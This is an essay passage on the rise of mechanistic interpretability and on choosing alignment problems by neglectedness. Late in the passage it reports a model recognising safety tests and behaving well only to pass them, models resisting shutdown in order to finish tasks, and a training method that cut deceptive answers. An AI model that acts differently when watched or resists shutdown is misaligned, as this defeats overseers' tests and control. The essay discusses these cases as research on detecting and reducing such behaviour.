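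Saphra and Wiegreffe see much less difference. They think mechanistic research on language models directly continued the older community's work, and that culture set the newcomers apart. Many came from outside the study of language, or outside machine learning altogether, because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival.

They do credit the newcomers with some advances. One concerns attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Given the sequence A B A B A, an induction head works with another head to find the B that followed an earlier A and predict B again. Previous researchers had described what single heads do, but Anthropic's team explained how two work together.

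Newcomers who thought the field was empty wasted effort. Many of them used probes, small models trained to read a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's internal numbers. By 2019, language researchers had shown that in a badly designed experiment, a probe could seem to get more information from random numbers than from a trained network. In 2023 one of them, Jacob Andreas, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Another, Yonatan Belinkov, complained that a new paper ignored about five years of work on its subject, including direct precedents and better baselines. Popular beginners' guides often started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so many new researchers would not have seen the earlier results.

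Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community, and they take many of their examples of reinvention from its members' posts on social media, so they may overstate the overlap. But the workshop and the conference track show that interpretability of language models was not neglected in 2021. Amodei, who has worked with Olah for years, does not claim that Olah was first either. He notes that people have tried to explain the behaviour of neural networks for nearly as long as the networks have existed, which is more than 70 years. He considers Olah unusual for seriously trying to understand everything inside them.

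Anyone who judges how neglected a field is by searching for its name can make the same mistake. In 2021, a search for "mechanistic interpretability" would have found Olah and a few colleagues but missed most of the people who had been studying the insides of language models under other names.

### How much of the growth Olah caused

Some of the field's growth traces back to Olah fairly directly. He coined its name, which spread after he and other members of the circuits group took it to Anthropic. Nanda wrote papers with him there before moving to Google DeepMind and training dozens of others. Saphra and Wiegreffe criticize the mechanistic community but credit it with the recent popularity of interpretability as a whole. They add that researchers from the older community increasingly describe their work as mechanistic, partly because that is what students and funders are looking for.

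Interest would have risen without him, though. The older community grew quickly between 2018 and 2020, as a new and much more capable kind of language model made people curious about how it worked. OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 then drew many more researchers into language research. Nanda attributes his own rapid rise mostly to luck, since someone who joins a small, fast-growing field at the right time can soon be among its most experienced people.

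The older community is the closest comparison group, because it studied similar questions without Olah. The success of language models was enough to make it a busy research field, but it did not attract the same rush of students and grants as the mechanistic community, which must therefore have added something. That could have been Olah's programme and his talent for explaining it, or the support of people worried about AI risk, who might have funded another approach to the same problem. Both arrived at about the same time and often through the same people, so the evidence is not enough to separate their effects.

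Particular results are easier to judge. Amodei says that Anthropic and others discovered in parallel that sparse autoencoders, the second models that researchers train to separate tangled features, could find understandable concepts in language models. That discovery would probably have happened at about the same time without Olah's team. In their history, Saphra and Wiegreffe describe no such parallel effort for the circuits work on image models, and that work is where Olah most likely did something that nobody else would soon have done.

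## Choosing an alignment problem by how few people work on it

Olah started from a question that fascinated him and an opinion about how to answer it. Many people who enter alignment research instead start by comparing problems, and give extra weight to those that few others work on. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* describes a widely used version of this method, and builds on earlier work by the charitable funder Coefficient Giving.

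### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The framework estimates how much good one more person would do by working on a problem. It splits the estimate into three factors, each with its own units:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

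Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness cancels the percentages and gives the good done per extra person. Suppose that solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, so solving each 1% of it does 10. Fifty people work on it, so one more raises the effort by 2%. If each 1% of extra effort solves 0.05% of the problem, the newcomer adds 10 × 0.05 × 2 = 1 unit of good.

Neglectedness looks the easiest factor to estimate because it only requires counting people or money. 80,000 Hours considers tractability the hardest because it depends on the future, and asks readers to guess what fraction of the problem doubling the effort would solve. It scores each factor so that two points mean a tenfold difference, which lets readers add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. A problem with 10 full-time workers scores four points higher on neglectedness than one with 1,000.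 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a comparison when the totals differ by at least four points, and considers a difference of three or less a close call.

The reason for counting people at all is diminishing returns. Researchers tend to take the best opportunities first, which leaves less for whoever comes next. The usual assumption is that progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people, R:

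progress = c ln(R),

where c measures how readily the problem yields to effort. Each doubling then adds the same amount, about 0.69c, whether the field grows from 10 people to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. One more person adds c ln((R + 1)/R), which is close to c/R.

Going from 10 to 11 people therefore adds 0.095c, and going from 1,000 to 1,001 adds 0.001c. The newcomer does more good in the small field unless importance times c is more than about 95 times as high in the large one. The essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that, if returns are logarithmic, most problems differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100. Someone who prefers the crowded field will usually have to argue that it is far more important.

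Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a separate justification for the logarithm in *Areas of endeavour*. He imagines a field of many distinct problems whose difficulty varies enormously. Suppose similar numbers of them take 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000 years of work. If harder problems are no more valuable on average, each group offers about the same total benefit but takes ten times as much work as the one before. So every tenfold increase in effort brings roughly the same benefit.

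He gets a similar result when researchers start with the problems that offer the best value for effort, and a slightly gentler decline when they know nothing and work on everything at once. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), he cites supporting data on drug approvals, industrial experience and the history of research. But his argument excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and alignment may be one of those fields.

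### Where the count misleads

Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can be inaccurate near the beginning of a field, which is where people who look for neglected problems want to use it. In *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), the animal welfare researcher saulius explains why. He had found several problems that apparently nobody was working on, such as the treatment of fish used as bait, and at first counted this as an advantage. Then he considered how hard it would be to start work on them. Newcomers have no earlier work to build on and no mentors, and they have to persuade funders to care about something unfamiliar.

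Set-up costs help explain why the first few people in a field may achieve almost nothing, a possibility Kitcher also considered. Recruiting others may therefore matter more than early results. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales but is unsure, because the first people to try a problem also find out whether it is worth more effort. saulius himself calls set-up costs a minor argument against new causes.

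A field may also have few people because progress in it is hard. 80,000 Hours estimates that ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think prevention is extremely hard. If everyone had the same goals and information, people would spread out until an additional person would do equal good in every occupied field. Any field still empty would be one where a person would do less good. Neglect is therefore a good sign only to the extent that other people's goals or information differ from those of the person choosing a field.

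80,000 Hours therefore advises readers to look for problems that others neglect for bad reasons, especially because they do not value the result. Someone who cares about an outcome ten times as much as the average person can expect about ten times the impact, by their own values, from working on it. Olah saw the same advantage in having unusual goals.

The number of people working on a problem also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. Suppose 1,000 people work on a field made up of 100 equal subfields of ten people each. A newcomer who counts only the people in one subfield seems to add 0.095c instead of 0.001c. But that subfield accounts for only a hundredth of what the whole field can achieve, so the newcomer really adds 0.00095c, and the apparent advantage disappears. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, and that importance and neglectedness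 must refer to exactly the same problem.

Some critics within effective altruism would drop neglectedness. They argue that since the percentages cancel, it is simpler to ask what the next person would achieve. Defenders reply that this is very hard to answer about a field you haven't studied, and that counting the people in it at least suggests whether the easy opportunities are gone. The count is most useful for making a shortlist. Once someone has a specific project in mind, they can learn more by finding out who has tried it and what happened.

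Critics also complain that people dismiss good projects because the surrounding field is busy. Defenders correctly answer that an overlooked project in a busy field is itself neglected, but in doing so they concede that the number of people in the field is the wrong measure.

The simple rule also treats people as interchangeable. 80,000 Hours thinks the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median person, and its scores for personal fit can differ between problems by a factor of 100. That is enough to cancel the advantage of a field with 10 people over one with 1,000.

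Olah's reasoning differs from the rule mainly because he claimed to know something about c. Counting people determines R, but c still has to be guessed, usually from what experts already think. Olah's insight was that people could understand neural networks much better than most researchers believed. He had few competitors because they doubted it. The insight also gave him something to work on when he entered the field, whereas someone attracted only by a low count still needs an idea.

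### Whether interpretability is still a good choice

About ten people worked on circuits in 2021, and hundreds now work on mechanistic interpretability. On 80,000 Hours' scale, growth from 10 to 200 people lowers a field's score by 2.6 points, which is not enough on its own to rule the field out. Whether the field has proved as tractable as Olah hoped matters more.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, answer that it has not. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, into an explanation short enough for a person to use. If that were possible, they suggest, developers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, where the dangers often are.

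They support this by listing methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. One is the saliency map, which hardly changed in a 2020 study when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers. That result counts against a method that Olah had deliberately distinguished from his own. A more damaging example involves Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in a single task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Olah's greatest fear in 2021 had been that his methods would fail on large models.

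Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field to receive fewer resources. They prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks helped to develop this approach, so he is recommending his own work.

Amodei had argued the opposite a month earlier, saying it was an ideal time to join the field because recent work on circuits in language models had opened many directions at once. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, in which case reliable diagnosis might come too late.

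In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) responds to the argument that neural networks are too complex to understand. He replies that people designed these networks and can observe everything inside them, while biologists make progress without either advantage. He also lists cases in which interpretability improved models. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of examining a network to find a record-setting image classifier.

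On safety, though, Potts largely agrees with the critics. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find the cause. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story.

A candidate problem appeared soon afterwards. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%, which partly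 repaired the safety test.

They did it with a direction found by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts, without reverse-engineering the model. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better. This is good evidence that knowing how to work inside a model is useful, but weak evidence for trying to understand all of it.

Neel Nanda had reached a similar view by July 2025. In his summary of their interview, Wiblin writes that Nanda moved from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead", and much of the evidence comes from his own team, which found that simple probes detected harmful requests better than more sophisticated methods. Sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 family of models had taken 20 petabytes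 of storage and about as much computation as training GPT-3.

The Google DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and now thinks it measured progress badly. It tracked how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's internal numbers, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable. The team learned more from practical tasks. For instance, it had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoders would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders did help researchers discover things they were not looking for, such as a goal deliberately hidden in a model.

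The team no longer treats complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. It now chooses a safety goal, finds a task on today's models that would show progress towards it, and tries the simplest methods first. It does not rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed, and calls it one bet among several. Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards work that should be useful sooner.

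If enough people follow them, full reverse-engineering could become neglected again. But the opportunity would differ from the one Olah saw in the early 2010s. Most people then had never tried reverse-engineering, whereas many of those leaving now spent years on it and can name the obstacles. A newcomer would need a specific reason to think those people are wrong. Cammarata's claim that design faults caused much of the apparent tangle in networks is the right kind of reason, if it survives testing.

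Applied interpretability has better evidence behind it but more competition. Nanda thinks the field is probably too popular compared with other alignment research. He attributes this partly to the romance of understanding an alien mind, and partly to good tutorials and the small amount of computing power a beginner needs. None of these makes the work more useful, so they are bad reasons to join the field, just as an unfashionable subject is a bad reason to avoid one. He still sees room for people much better suited to interpretability than to anything else, because he thinks AI safety as a whole has too few people.

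### Looking for neglected ideas on purpose

AE Studio, a software company in Los Angeles, chooses which alignment research to pursue partly by how neglected it is. In *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* (2023), the company argued that alignment researchers had explored too few of the plausible ideas and proposed to pursue several unusual ones at the same time.

Its best-known result comes from self-other overlap, a training method that draws on neuroscience research on empathy. The method trains a model so that its internal activity is similar whether it processes text about itself or comparable text about someone else. Researchers hope that a model that distinguishes less between itself and others will be less likely to deceive. Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, using a story in which a model could mislead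 a burglar about where to find a valuable object. After the training, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters gave deceptive answers 17.2% of the time, down from 73.6%.

This is a large effect on a simple kind of lie, but it does not show that the method would stop a capable model from deceiving people strategically. We also can't judge from one promising result how often neglected ideas succeed, because we would need a record of the ones that failed. AE Studio's example does suggest that researchers can combine the two approaches by using neglect to decide where to look and an insight from another field to decide what to try.

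### Counting AI researchers

Counting people now understates how much work a problem receives, because AI systems do some of the research. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet alone, and Amodei describes using an AI system to work out what such features mean. Google DeepMind says one of the field's successes is that researchers have made some investigations systematic enough for AI agents to carry out.

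If ten people work on a problem and agents do the work of another 90, one more person adds about 0.01c instead of 0.095c. That amount can also change within days, because a laboratory can assign agents to a new problem much faster than it can hire people. A shortage of human researchers is therefore a poor reason to choose a problem if success is easy to measure and somebody has already described the failure clearly.

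Choosing a research problem is harder to delegate to an AI agent than choosing a method. An agent can try many methods and keep whichever scores best on a clear measure, but it may take months to find out whether a problem was a good choice. People with good research taste can therefore probably contribute most where nobody has yet worked out what to measure.

### A procedure for choosing

It helps to start with a question narrow enough to answer. "Interpretability" is too broad to test or to count who works on it. "Can a probe trained on one model detect when a different model recognises a test?" is specific enough, as long as its importance is judged just as narrowly. Answering it would help with one part of safety testing but would not solve alignment.

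The count should include people and agents working on that question under any name, including those from neighbouring fields. Unless a thorough search shows otherwise, 80,000 Hours assumes that even an obscure problem receives at least $1 million a year, equivalent on its scale to about ten full-time workers. The number of agents may change, so it is more useful to find out whether a laboratory could soon automate the work.

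If the number of people working on the problem is still low, a newcomer needs to explain why. If others tried and left, the newcomer should be able to say what has changed since. Without any explanation, it is safer to assume that other researchers know something the newcomer does not.

Researchers can test a problem briefly before committing to it for long. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind aims to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks and then look for a task that would confirm what it found. Simple methods can settle a question in that time. When other researchers reported that models resisted being shut down, a member of the team read the reasoning that the models wrote out before acting. The models were trying to finish the problems they had been given. Telling them that another AI would complete the work eliminated the resistance, so the team ended the project.

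Before starting, the researcher should also write down what result would be a reason to leave. For the probe, it might be that after three months it still detects tests no better than reading the model's written reasoning does. A field that needs a lot of set-up deserves a longer deadline, but the researcher should still name a result that would count as failure.
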